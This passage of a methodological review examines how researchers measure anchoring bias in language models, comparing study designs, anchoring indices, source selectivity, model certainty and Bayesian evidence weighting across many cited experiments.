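Those last two versions don't test irrelevant numbers, because a string with its correct length is a worked example. Seeing what 20 symbols look like could reasonably lead a model to revise its estimate in either direction. The first two versions are better tests of irrelevant numbers, but the researchers recorded only GPT-3's most probable answer to each prompt, so they could have missed a small effect. They also used code instead of ordinary questions, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

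A year later, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) reported anchoring in nearly all of the 20 models tested. Each model played a manager deciding what share of a resource, such as a marketing budget, to allocate. The control prompt asked for an allocation between 0% and 100%. The other prompt first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than a specific percentage, such as 87%. The models averaged 0.39 on the study's own scale, which runs from −1 to 1 and is not the anchoring index. Scores ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku.

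A program picked the percentages, but the prompt didn't include this fact. A manager who hears "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" might fairly conclude that 87% is a normal amount. There is also no correct allocation to check the answer against. The question changed the models' choices, but the result can't show whether they anchored mechanically or used the number as evidence.

These two studies disagree about whether models anchor, but they also used very different controls:

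| Experiment | No-number baseline | High and low pair | Number from an unrelated source | No comparison question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaki and colleagues, unrelated variables | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malberg and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| SynAnchors, one-step | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SynAnchors, two-step | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*, random generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

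None of them used a non-numeric string.

### One question, 2,430 experiments

Differences in design can change the result completely. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, showed this by running one anchoring study in every combination of a set of reasonable choices. She used nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families and five estimation questions. The system prompt, which gives a model general instructions before the question, either assigned a human persona, offered an incentive or was left out. She set the anchors at three distances and presented them in a comparison, embedded in the prompt or as an incidental mention. She calculated the anchoring index for each set of answers with and without outliers.

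This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the study, each with its own index. Sorted from lowest to highest, the indexes form a specification curve. It starts below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchors, and ends above 1, where the estimates were further apart than the anchors. The range Vaccaro gives for people, 0.3 to 0.6, falls within the curve's range.

A researcher could therefore pick versions that show human-like anchoring in three models from three different companies and present this as a robust finding, while another could pick versions that show no anchoring. Neither would have to invent data or do anything unusual in the analysis. They might not realise they were choosing, if they adjusted the prompt until the experiment gave the result they expected. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and the abandoned versions don't appear in the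 published paper.

A single published index is hard to interpret for this reason. An index of 0.4 might be typical of the model, or it might be the highest of 50 that the researchers tried. Readers can't tell which unless the paper reports the other versions or the researchers committed to one in advance. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, prompts and analysis before collecting data. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* preregistered 45 tests covering five biases in October 2026, and 11 came out in the predicted direction.

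The curve doesn't show that every index is arbitrary, though, and Vaccaro presents it as an illustration, not a study of whether models anchor. Some of the spread reflects real differences, since models vary and incidental numbers affect people less than comparisons do. Even a perfectly rational reasoner's index can depend on how far away the anchors are, as the earlier example with gross mistakes showed. Averaging over all these conditions would hide the differences a researcher wants to know about.

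Chance also adds to the spread, especially when the anchors are close together, because the index divides by the gap between them. A chance difference of 5,000 books between two groups of answers produces an index of 0.03 if the anchors are 180,000 apart, but 0.5 if they are 10,000 apart. Each point on the curve also comes from a single question, whereas most studies average over many, so their indices are more stable than the points on the curve. If indices for single questions typically scatter by 0.5 around their mean, an average over 50 questions scatters by only about 0.07. But more questions can't correct for the choice of model, system prompt or delivery, because those affect all the questions at once.

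Studies that vary the wording within one design find less dramatic differences. *Don't Look at the Numbers* gave three image-scoring models the same numbers in four wordings. All four shifted the scores, but by different amounts, which the researchers attribute to what each wording implied about why the number was there. In its main experiment, with six models, the number explained between 18% and 77% of the variation in scores. *Anchors in the Machine* used five wordings and two pairs of anchors on six older models, and the shifts generally stayed positive when the anchors changed. So the direction of the effect may be fairly stable within a task even though its size is not. But neither study varied as much as Vaccaro did, and changing the task could matter more than changing the wording.

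### Known answers

A model that can recall how many countries there are in Africa will give the right number after any anchor. Its anchoring index will be zero, but an irrelevant number could still shift its estimate when it is uncertain. Because known answers can only hide anchoring, they are no reason to doubt experiments that find an effect.

Questions whose answers a model already knows make comparisons between models unreliable. Two models might be equally prone to anchoring, each shifting on half of the questions it can't answer. If one knows the answers to 10 of 40 questions and the other knows 30, the first will appear anchored on 37.5% of the questions and the second on 12.5%. These figures are close to the one-step results for Phi-3.5-mini and GPT-4o, which were 37% and 13%. A difference in knowledge could account for the whole gap between those two models, though the gap may have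 another cause.

The SynAnchors annotators tried to avoid this by choosing obscure facts, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. But that fact is easy to find online, and a question that is obscure to a small model may be familiar to a large one. Shaki and colleagues had a better solution. They used the lengths of random strings, which no model could have memorised. Researchers who use factual questions can limit the comparison to those where both models' baseline answers vary, or they can measure confidence directly, as Owusu and Feldman (2026) did in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*.

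### Many answers to few questions

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) ran 200 queries on five models, with 20 runs per model for each of two anchors. All 200 asked for the launch price of the same smartwatch. Repeating the question shows precisely how a model answers it, but 20 identical answers are no better than one as evidence of whether the model anchors on other products or in other kinds of estimate.

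The uncertainty in an average index has two parts. Suppose an experiment uses $Q$ questions with $n$ answers each, the true effect varies between questions with standard deviation $d_q$, and individual answers to a question vary with standard deviation $d_a$. The standard error of the average effect is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_q^2}{Q} + \frac{d_a^2}{Qn}}$$

More answers per question reduce only the second part. With $d_q = 0.3$ and $d_a = 0.5$, an experiment with 40 questions and 100 answers to each has a standard error of about 0.048. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent would give 0.009, which is far too small. Collecting only 10 answers per question would raise the standard error slightly, to 0.054, while using only five questions with 100 answers each would raise it to 0.136.

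The choice of what to count as the sample can change whether a result is significant. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested whether making models restate the numbers in a prompt weakens anchoring, and found that it did on all five anchoring questions. When each combination of model and question counted as a separate observation, the confidence interval excluded zero. When the five questions were the sample, the result just missed significance (p = .057), and the paper described the effect as suggestive instead of established. Many experiments on irrelevant anchors report only the first kind of analysis.

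### Doubting the label

The hardest problem is that a model may not believe the number is random. A little doubt justifies a small shift in its estimate, as the example in the previous section showed. How much doubt is reasonable also depends on the number itself.

The model in the earlier example has a prior with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The prompt says that a generator picked a number between 0 and 1,000. The model initially assigns a 5% chance that this is false and the number came from an informed person whose typical error is 20. If the number is 150, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 13%, because an informed person is more likely than the generator to produce a number so close to the model's estimate. If the number is 120, the chance rises to 37%. Bayesian updating therefore justifies an index of 0.07 for anchors of 150 and 50, and 0.18 for anchors of 120 and 80.

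Experimenters often compute anchors from the true answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* multiplied or divided the true answer by 1.5 and attributed the resulting numbers to a random generator. This keeps the anchors plausible and makes questions comparable, but the numbers aren't actually random, and a model with a rough idea of the answer could notice that they are suspiciously close to it.

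Researchers can avoid this by drawing the numbers at random from the range stated in the prompt, although many will be absurd and have little effect. They can also use a number that describes something else, as the SynAnchors one-step questions do. Even if someone had chosen the figure of 939 socks deliberately, it would be no evidence of how many trees are in the Amazon.

A model may shift its estimate towards a number labelled as random because it doubts the label. To check this, researchers can attribute the same number to a reliable source in another prompt. If the estimate shifts just as far in both cases, doubt about the label is an unlikely explanation, because the model would have to find the random generator as credible as the reliable source. Asking the model whether it believed the label is less helpful, since people who call an anchor uninformative still shift towards it.

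## Experiments that present the same number as noise and as evidence

Researchers can keep the number in a prompt fixed and change only its stated source. In the library example, one prompt attributes the 200,000 to a random generator and another to the town's librarian. If the model's estimate moves further towards 200,000 when the librarian supplies the number, the difference must come from the description of the source.

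Presenting the same number as noise and as evidence is the most direct behavioural test of evidence use because little changes except the number's stated source. The number has the same tokens and is equally plausible in both prompts, and the model is just as likely to have learned the answer. The words around the number differ, however, and "librarian" might suggest a larger library. Testing each source with both a high and a low number cancels that effect, so the test needs four prompts. The "higher or lower?" question must also appear with both sources or with neither.

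Suppose the librarian's figure has an evidential weight of 0.5, meaning that a Bayesian reasoner would move half of the way towards it. Different ways of treating numbers then give different results:

| How the model treats the number | Index, random generator | Index, librarian | Source selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical anchoring only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Evidence use only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
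| Both, added together | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Already knows the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Random generator against reference source

An-Sheng Jhang ran this comparison as Experiment A of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The main run used 50 factual questions, 30 from the SynAnchors set and 20 that Jhang wrote. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Two prompts attributed these numbers to an unrelated random-number generator, and two others attributed the same numbers to a "reliable reference source". A fifth prompt had no anchor. Each model answered each question with all five prompts in separate conversations, once giving a single estimate and once giving five, for 500 answers per model.

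For each question and each source $c$, Jhang calculated the anchoring index from natural logarithms:

$$AI_c = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

Source selectivity is the difference between the two indices:

$$S = AI_{\text{informative}} - AI_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

Take an invented question about the height of a lighthouse that is really 60 metres tall. The anchors are 90 and 40. A model answers 63 and 57 when the numbers come from the random generator, and 81 and 45 when they come from the reference source. Then

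$$AI_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{\ln(63/57)}{\ln(90/40)} = \frac{0.100}{0.811} = 0.12, \qquad AI_{\text{informative}} = \frac{\ln(81/45)}{\ln(90/40)} = \frac{0.588}{0.811} = 0.72$$

and the selectivity is 0.60.

The ordinary index gives the same two figures here, but the scales diverge when a model's estimates are far from the truth. Suppose another model greatly overestimates the heights of lighthouses and answers 330 and 300 after the random numbers. The ordinary index is 30 / 50, or 0.6, which looks like strong anchoring. On the log scale it is 0.12, because the answers differ by only 10%. The log index therefore doesn't rise just because a model's estimates are large.

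### What the models did

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that Jhang ran without written reasoning, came close to repeating anchors that the prompt had described as random. When it gave a single estimate, its average index for these irrelevant anchors was about 0.946. The high anchor was always 2.25 times the low one, so this index means that the model's answers differed by a factor of about 2.15. On the lighthouse question, that would be like answering 88 after an anchor of 90 and 41 after an anchor of 40.

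Doubt about the label can't plausibly explain a shift this large. Even if Qwen3-8B were certain that the number didn't come from a random generator, an index of 0.946 would be justified only if the number's real source had a typical error less than a quarter of the model's own. The result is strong evidence of mechanical anchoring, at least in this model with these prompts.

The larger open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an index of only 0.039, so its answers after high and low anchors differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices for irrelevant anchors. In an analysis fixed in advance, Jhang found that neither Sonnet's index nor gpt-oss-120b's was significantly above zero.

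Irrelevant numbers may still affect these two models. Jhang chose an index of 0.10 as the smallest effect that would matter. Most questions had only one answer per prompt, and if a model's answers to a repeated question typically vary by 20%, that variation alone would give the average index over 50 questions a standard error of about 0.05. Selectivity combines four answers instead of two, so its standard error would be about 0.07, and a true selectivity of 0.10 would be hard to detect.

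A model's index for irrelevant anchors also limits its selectivity. Qwen3-8B had already moved nearly all the way to the random number, so its average selectivity could exceed about 0.05 only if it moved past the reference source's figure, which would be strange for a model using that figure as evidence. A model like gpt-oss-120b, which moved little towards the random number, has almost the whole scale available, and nearly all of any shift towards the reference source's figure would depend on the source. Jhang found that models did not respond uniformly to the two descriptions.

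These results come from one pair of wordings, "random-number generator" and "reliable reference source", which differ about as much as two descriptions of a source can. Subtler wordings could give much smaller differences. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of a single anchoring study are a reason to test several wordings of each source before treating a model's selectivity as a fixed trait.

### Asking for five estimates

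In the other response format, the model gave five estimates and a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. The idea is that considering several values may make a model rely less on the one in the prompt. Qwen3-8B's index for irrelevant anchors fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Both results are descriptive, and the preregistered test found no significant change in Sonnet 5.5's index.

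The index may rise because a model asked for five estimates can include the anchor as one of them. Suppose a model answers 60 metres whenever it gives a single estimate. Asked for five, it gives the anchor a weight of 0.2 and divides the remaining weight among values that average 60. With the high and low anchors, its final estimates are 66 and 56, an index of 0.20. Nobody has shown that gpt-oss-120b did this, but the example shows how a random number could affect a model's estimates in one format and not in another, without any change in the model's beliefs about lighthouses.

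A fall in the index for irrelevant anchors isn't necessarily an improvement either. If the five-estimate format makes a model less responsive to every number, the index for informative anchors falls too, and the model makes less use of good evidence. Jhang's experiment on everyday decisions suggests that this can happen, because advice from an informed adviser had less effect on gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash when they gave five estimates. Selectivity is therefore a better measure of a remedy than the index for irrelevant anchors alone.

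### Models that knew the answers

Jhang excluded GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which differed in reasoning effort, from the confirmatory anchoring tests. All three had failed a screening rule for known answers in a trial run with ten other questions.

The exclusion makes sense because a model that knows the lighthouse's height has a selectivity of zero. A model that knew nothing and ignored every number would also score zero, even though it would be discarding the reference source's evidence. The model that knows the height is right to reject the figure of 90 because it has better information than a source that is wrong by half. Jhang therefore describes selectivity as a measure of sensitivity to the source's description, not of accuracy.

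However, excluding whole models removed three of the six configurations. Jhang kept Qwen3-8B only for description and ran no confirmatory tests on it, so the most dramatic number in the experiment was not formally tested. The formal tests cover only Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Stronger models could be included if the experiment used random quantities, like the string lengths that Shaki and colleagues used.

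### Other contrasts between sources

The decisions experiment gives further evidence that models distinguish random labels from informed ones. Models answered 32 questions about choices such as software settings and insurance add-ons, giving the probability that one option was better for the person described. Some prompts said that an option was already in place because it had been randomly assigned. Others said that an independent adviser had recommended it after reviewing the person's circumstances.

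Switching the advice from one option to the other changed the probability by more than 5 percentage points in all six configurations. The effects of the random assignments were often small, and none passed its confirmatory test. Evidence use predicts this pattern. But the adviser recommended an option rather than giving a number, so the result doesn't show that the same models would distinguish informative numbers from random ones as well. Qwen3-8B also responded to the advice but still nearly copied random numbers.

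Jhang cites *AnchorBench: A Multi-Pathway Benchmark for the Anchoring Effect in LLMs* (Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) as the most relevant earlier work. The benchmark separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several pathways by which a number can enter a prompt. Plausibility and relevance differ, because a random generator can produce a plausible height for a lighthouse and a reference book can contain an absurd misprint. A model might also respond more to plausible numbers without considering their source, as in the resource-rational and Bayesian models of human anchoring. Comparing plausible anchors with irrelevant ones therefore isolates evidence use only when both conditions use the same number.

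Sources can also differ in how credible they are. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini the role of a pricing strategist and a detailed product description. The prompt suggested a price and attributed it to an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm. Across more than 350,000 recommendations, both models gave less weight to suggestions as they became economically implausible.

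Claude generally moved further towards a suggestion when its source was more credible. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the source mattered most when the suggested price matched the one the model would have recommended anyway. When the suggestion was further away, the recommendation depended mainly on the suggested price and much less on the source, even though these were the cases where deciding how far to move mattered most.

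An intern may know the product well, so an intern's price can be relevant evidence. The experiment therefore can't isolate the mechanical part of the shift, but it can show whether a model gives a price more weight when its source is more credible. Even Claude's pattern is ambiguous, because a consulting firm has both more expertise and more standing than an intern, and Claude could be responding to either.

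### Hints from an expert

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024), an early study, gives the clearest example of why a shift in an estimate is not necessarily a bias. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with hints that included figures attributed to an expert. It treats the models' sensitivity to such hints as anchoring bias, although an expert's figure can also be evidence.

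However, a hint worded as an expert's figure is an informative anchor. Suppose a model's anchoring index after such hints is 0.45. The formula for evidential weight gives the same value if the expert's typical error is about 1.1 times the model's own uncertainty, which would make the expert mediocre. If the expert's typical error were half the model's uncertainty, the right weight would be 0.8, and the model would have moved too little. All of the shift could therefore be evidence use, and what looks like bias could even be excessive caution.

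The shift could also be largely mechanical. If the same numbers had produced an index of 0.40 when attributed to a random generator, the expert label would account for only 0.05 of the 0.45. If they had produced an index of 0.05, the label would account for 0.40. The expert index alone is equally consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from it how much of the reported bias was a mistake. The hints were misleading, but a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that from the prompt.

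Lou and Sun also tried to reduce the effect with four prompting strategies: asking the model to reason step by step, think about relevant principles, ignore the hint, or reflect on its answer. These strategies were not enough. Lou and Sun concluded that models need hints from a range of angles, so that no single piece of information dominates.

The failure of step-by-step reasoning, principles and reflection is weak evidence that the shift was irrational, because a careful reasoner who trusts an expert should still trust the expert after thinking it over. Removing the shift completely might have made the answers worse in ordinary use, where experts are usually better than chance. The instruction to ignore the hint is more informative, because a model that follows it should give its baseline answer however good the expert is. A remaining shift shows that the model failed to set the number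 aside. Schultze and colleagues found that people have the same difficulty with advice they know to be useless.

Giving a model both a high and a low hint can reduce the shift in its estimate, but it doesn't show why the model shifted. Suppose the model that estimated 100 receives reports of 150 and 50 from equally good sources. A Bayesian reasoner would stay at 100 because the reports cancel out. A mechanically anchored model would also stay at 100 if both numbers shifted its estimate by the same amount. Collecting several hints is sensible in practice, since independent sources with different errors are more accurate together than any of them alone. But a model that answers 100 after both hints may be as vulnerable to a single random number as it was before.

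### What selectivity can't show

A model can distinguish between sources and still give both of them too much weight. In the table at the start of this section, the model that combines evidence use with mechanical anchoring has a selectivity of 0.5, the same as the perfect Bayesian. But it moves 30% of the way to a random number, which it should ignore, and 80% of the way to a librarian's figure, when 50% would be correct. Reporting only the selectivity would hide both errors, so the two indices need to appear alongside it.

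Selectivity can also understate evidence use. The table assumes that the mechanical part is a fixed amount added to the evidential part, but a model might instead combine them in sequence. Suppose it first moves by the correct weight $w$, and the anchor then pulls it a share $b$ of the remaining distance. The index is $b$ for an irrelevant anchor and $w + b(1 - w)$ for an informative one, so

$$S = w(1 - b)$$

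With $w = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.5 and the selectivity is 0.4, half the weight the model gave to the evidence. If Qwen3-8B worked this way, with $b$ at 0.946, its selectivity would be about 0.04 even if it had weighed the source perfectly. When a model's irrelevant index is close to 1, a selectivity near zero is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores sources.

An average index can also hide how individual answers behave. When Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeatedly pressed Claude to reconsider, it responded to plausible but distant suggestions either by adopting the suggested price exactly or by staying near its original recommendation, with very few answers in between. If the two kinds of response were equally common, the average weight would be about 0.5, even though almost no answer moved halfway.

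The same experiment shows that a model can distinguish between sources by credibility and still use evidence poorly. After Claude had committed to a price, a single follow-up that restated the suggestion and its source often made it switch. Repeating the same consulting firm's figure adds no information, so a Bayesian reasoner who had already taken it into account would not change the price.

Finally, a model may respond to the word "reliable" without weighing how reliable the source is. Its training data contains many texts in which the figure in a trusted reference work is the answer, and a prompt that calls a source reliable can read as an instruction to use its figure. Such a model would score high on selectivity in a two-source experiment, but its estimates would move just as far if the prompt added that the source was typically wrong by 40%.

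Researchers could check for this by stating several different error rates while keeping the source's name and standing the same. Suppose the model's prior has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, so that its own estimates are typically off by about 40%. The correct weights are then:

| Source's typical error (log scale) | Evidential weight |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
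| 0.8 | 0.20 |

If a model responds only to the label, its index would stay the same down this table. If it weighs reliability, the index should fall steadily, even if the model gives the number somewhat too much or too little weight throughout. Jhang's belief-updating problems give models exact error rates, but for medical-style tests rather than anchors.

The correct weights still depend on each model's prior, so two models could have very different selectivities on the same questions even if both used the evidence perfectly.

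## Experiments that vary what the model already knows

If models use numbers as evidence, the anchoring index should fall as prior certainty rises. Prior certainty is how concentrated a model's probabilities over the possible answers are before it receives the anchor. For example, a model that has learned how many books the Portuguese library holds can ignore the librarian's figure, while a model that has no information about the town has little other evidence to use.

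### Familiar facts and invented quantities

Joy Bose tested the two extremes in PsyAgentBench, the set of experiments behind *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. The model gpt-oss-120b estimated either general-knowledge quantities or quantities Bose had made up, such as figures for invented commodities. Bose told the model in half of the prompts that the study was about anchoring bias, and presented the same questions as a routine estimation task in the other half. Bose also varied a one-sentence personality description, which gave six conditions for each kind of quantity, with 150 to 160 answers per condition.

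On the familiar facts, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six conditions. On the invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor.

Bose's earlier drafts called this pattern mechanical, but the paper now gives equal weight to the possibility that repeating the anchor is rational, since the anchor is the only information in the prompt when the quantity is invented. The formula for evidential weight is consistent with this, because a model knows almost nothing about an invented quantity and so its $\sigma$ is very large. The same argument can't justify Qwen3-8B's similar index in Jhang's experiment, because the model was told in the prompt that the numbers were random.

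Bose's results are also consistent with mechanical anchoring. Knowing the answer could hide any pull from the anchor, and the model has no estimate of its own to counter that pull when the quantity is invented. Telling the model that the number for an invented quantity came from a random generator would help distinguish the two explanations. The correct index would then drop from nearly 1 to 0, so an index that stayed high would point to mechanical anchoring. Jhang's random numbers barely moved gpt-oss-120b, which suggests it would ignore the number in this test too, but Jhang's questions were about real facts, so the model may have had its own estimates to rely on.

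People have partial knowledge of most quantities, and their anchoring index is about 0.49. Bose points out that gpt-oss-120b showed no such intermediate values, but Bose's questions could not have revealed them, because the model either knew the answer or could not have known anything about it. Distinguishing bias from sensible use of the anchor would require questions on which the model has varying degrees of partial knowledge. The design allows such questions, but Bose has not yet tested them.

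The figures are also less reliable than their precision suggests. Each condition consists of 20 runs of about eight questions, and a median of zero could hide shifts on a minority of questions. On the invented quantities, 3% to 4% of answers were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor, so the model's answers did not always stay close to an implausible number.

### Memorised experiments

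A model may also know the experiment, and might reproduce the published result when it recognises the set-up. This could create an anchoring effect where none would otherwise exist.

Bose checks for this with named and unnamed prompts, and another of the PsyAgentBench experiments shows why the check matters. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a group of actors gives an obviously wrong answer, and the participant often goes along with it. gpt-oss-120b went along 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer, but never when the prompt described a routine task.

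Naming the bias in the prompt had no such effect on anchoring. The index for familiar facts stayed at 0.000, so gpt-oss-120b did not imitate the famous result. The results for invented quantities are less informative, because their index was already close to 1 and had little room to rise. Bose also hasn't tested whether a model can recognise an experiment that the prompt doesn't name.

Other work suggests that recognition is a smaller problem than it might seem. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models. Given only the materials, open-weight models named the source paper 0.11% of the time and proprietary models 3.26% of the time, and recognition had no apparent effect on how closely their answers matched people's. But few of those experiments are as famous as the wheel of fortune experiment. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used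 12 classic studies and found that recognising a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result.

Invented quantities avoid both kinds of memory, but they also remove the knowledge that the experiment is supposed to vary.

### Certainty and the slot machine

Owusu and Feldman used real questions and measured how certain the models were about each one. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, each in three versions: a base model trained only to continue text, one tuned to follow instructions, and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its output. The 50 questions came from a public dataset of anchoring experiments on people. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. They posed it either on its own or after a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79.

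The models did not write answers. The researchers calculated the probability of each of nine candidate answers, which for Gandhi ran from 64 to 79. The highest of the nine probabilities without an anchor was their measure of certainty. To measure the anchor's effect, they used total variation distance, which adds up the changes in all the probabilities and halves the result:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| p_i - q_i \right|$$

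Here $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$ without the anchor and $q_i$ its probability with the anchor. In the library example, an anchor changed the probabilities of three answers from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The distance is (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.1, so a tenth of the probability moved from the first answer to the other two. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and ignores direction. If the probabilities had changed to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, away from the anchor, the distance would also be 0.1.

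More certain models moved less. Across all six models, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a 0.037 decrease in the distance (p = .001), meaning about four percentage points less probability moved. The accuracy of a model's original estimate made no detectable difference once the analysis included certainty, so a confidently wrong model resisted the slot machine about as well as a confidently right one. These results held on an expanded set of 99 questions.

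Owusu and Feldman also conclude that training after the base stage strengthens the link between certainty and resistance, but this conclusion depends heavily on Qwen. When each model was analyzed separately, the coefficient for Llama barely changed, from −0.055 in the base version to −0.053 in the instruction-tuned version. Qwen's went from −0.023 to −0.084 between the same two versions, but it was only −0.017 in the distilled version, which has a different base model specialized for mathematics.

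Some of the measured movement may not be anchoring. The prompt without an anchor had no slot machine sentence, so the measured movement includes the effect of adding any odd sentence, and an uncertain model may be easier to disturb in general. Overall, 82.5% of the shifts went towards the anchor, but after low anchors, the instruction-tuned Qwen moved towards the anchor only half the time, no better than chance.

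High anchors moved the probabilities more than low ones, and the difference was clear in four of the six models taken separately. The researchers suggest that models are more sensitive to numbers that extend the range upwards. Another possibility is that the high anchors were more plausible. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor of 79 is nearly right and the low anchor of 64 is far off. A model with a rough idea of the answer would already give more probability to numbers near 79, so an anchor there could have a larger effect. If the high anchor is also closer to the truth in many of the other questions, the asymmetry has more to do with plausibility than direction.

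### Why certainty alone proves little

Owusu and Feldman measured how the size of an error varies with certainty. A number from a slot machine carries no information about Gandhi, so it should not move any model's estimate, however certain the model is. The link between certainty and resistance only resembles Bayesian reasoning, in which a firm view resists change whether or not it is correct.

The same pattern can also arise without any weighing of evidence. Suppose that seeing a number slightly raises the score of the matching answer, by a fixed amount $\delta$, whatever the question. If that answer had probability $p$ before, its new probability is

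$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

The other answers shrink in proportion, so the total variation distance is just $p' - p$. Take nine candidates, a nudge of $\delta = 1$ and an anchor that matches one of the less likely answers:

| Probability of the top answer | Probability of the anchor's answer, before | After | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (all nine equal) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
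| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The nudge is the same in each row, but it moves the flat distribution more than eight times as far as the peaked one. The size of the shift doesn't depend on whether the peak is in the right place, which would explain why accuracy didn't matter.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that hints had close to the effect of a fixed nudge on three small reasoning models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a sentence saying that the user's dog thinks the answer is C, and sampled each model's answer hundreds of times. They measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which a fixed nudge raises by exactly $\delta$. The average shift was roughly the same whether the model had originally given the hinted answer a probability of 10% or 90%. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the dog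 hint raised the log-odds by about 2.4, which would move a probability of 10% to 55% and a probability of 90% to 99%.

Bayes' rule also adds a constant to the log-odds, so a constant shift doesn't prove that the models ignore evidence. The constant should depend on how accurate the source is. Guo and colleagues therefore told two of the models how often a predictor was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its hint should have no effect.

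| Stated accuracy | Correct shift in log-odds | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

Both models followed a predictor that was guessing, and even one that was usually wrong. Their shifts grew with the stated accuracy, but far too little. At 95%, Qwen's shift was almost exactly right, so testing only that accuracy would have suggested that the model weighed evidence correctly. Both models are very small and chose between lettered options, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models or to open-ended estimates.

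Guo and colleagues showed how training could produce such a nudge in a toy version of the problem. They rewarded a small network equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to shift towards both, though less towards the uninformative one. This is a simple form of the deference that human ratings might teach a chat model.

Models that are more certain of their own answers are also less influenced by numbers that deserve attention. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered the answers in reference documents and found that models adopted a document's answer less often when they had given their own a higher probability. A document is usually good evidence, so it is sensible for a model to rely on it less when certain. Any reliance on a number from a slot machine is a mistake, and certainty only makes the mistake smaller. Since the pattern appears with both,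 finding it in another model wouldn't show whether that model was anchoring or using evidence.

### Crossing knowledge with reliability

An experiment can distinguish anchoring from evidence use if it varies both the model's knowledge and the source's reliability. Kawada and Kellis (2026) come closest to this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They used arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, which they could make easier or harder, and estimated each model's ability on each problem from 48 unaided attempts. They then showed the model a result, often a wrong one, from either a user or a tool.

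Knowledge protected models less than one would expect from Bose's zeros. On problems that models always solved unaided, a wrong but close result cut their accuracy from 100% to 41%. On problems they almost never solved, such a result raised accuracy from 0.4% to 16%, presumably because it was near the answer.

Kawada and Kellis also measured how much of a model's original preference survived. A Bayesian reasoner adds the evidence to its full prior log-odds between two answers, so its prior has a weight of 1. In nine models the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, a model that favoured its own answer by 99 to 1 would favour it by only about 6 to 1 before counting the evidence for the other answer. In every model the weight was lower when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user. For Gemma-4-E4B it was 0.60 with users and 0.00 with tools. Guo and colleagues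 found weights close to 1, perhaps because their models wrote out their reasoning first, or because the tasks were so different.

Part of the problem may be that models overreact to being contradicted. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that advice against a model's first choice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with 1.1 times for advice supporting that choice.

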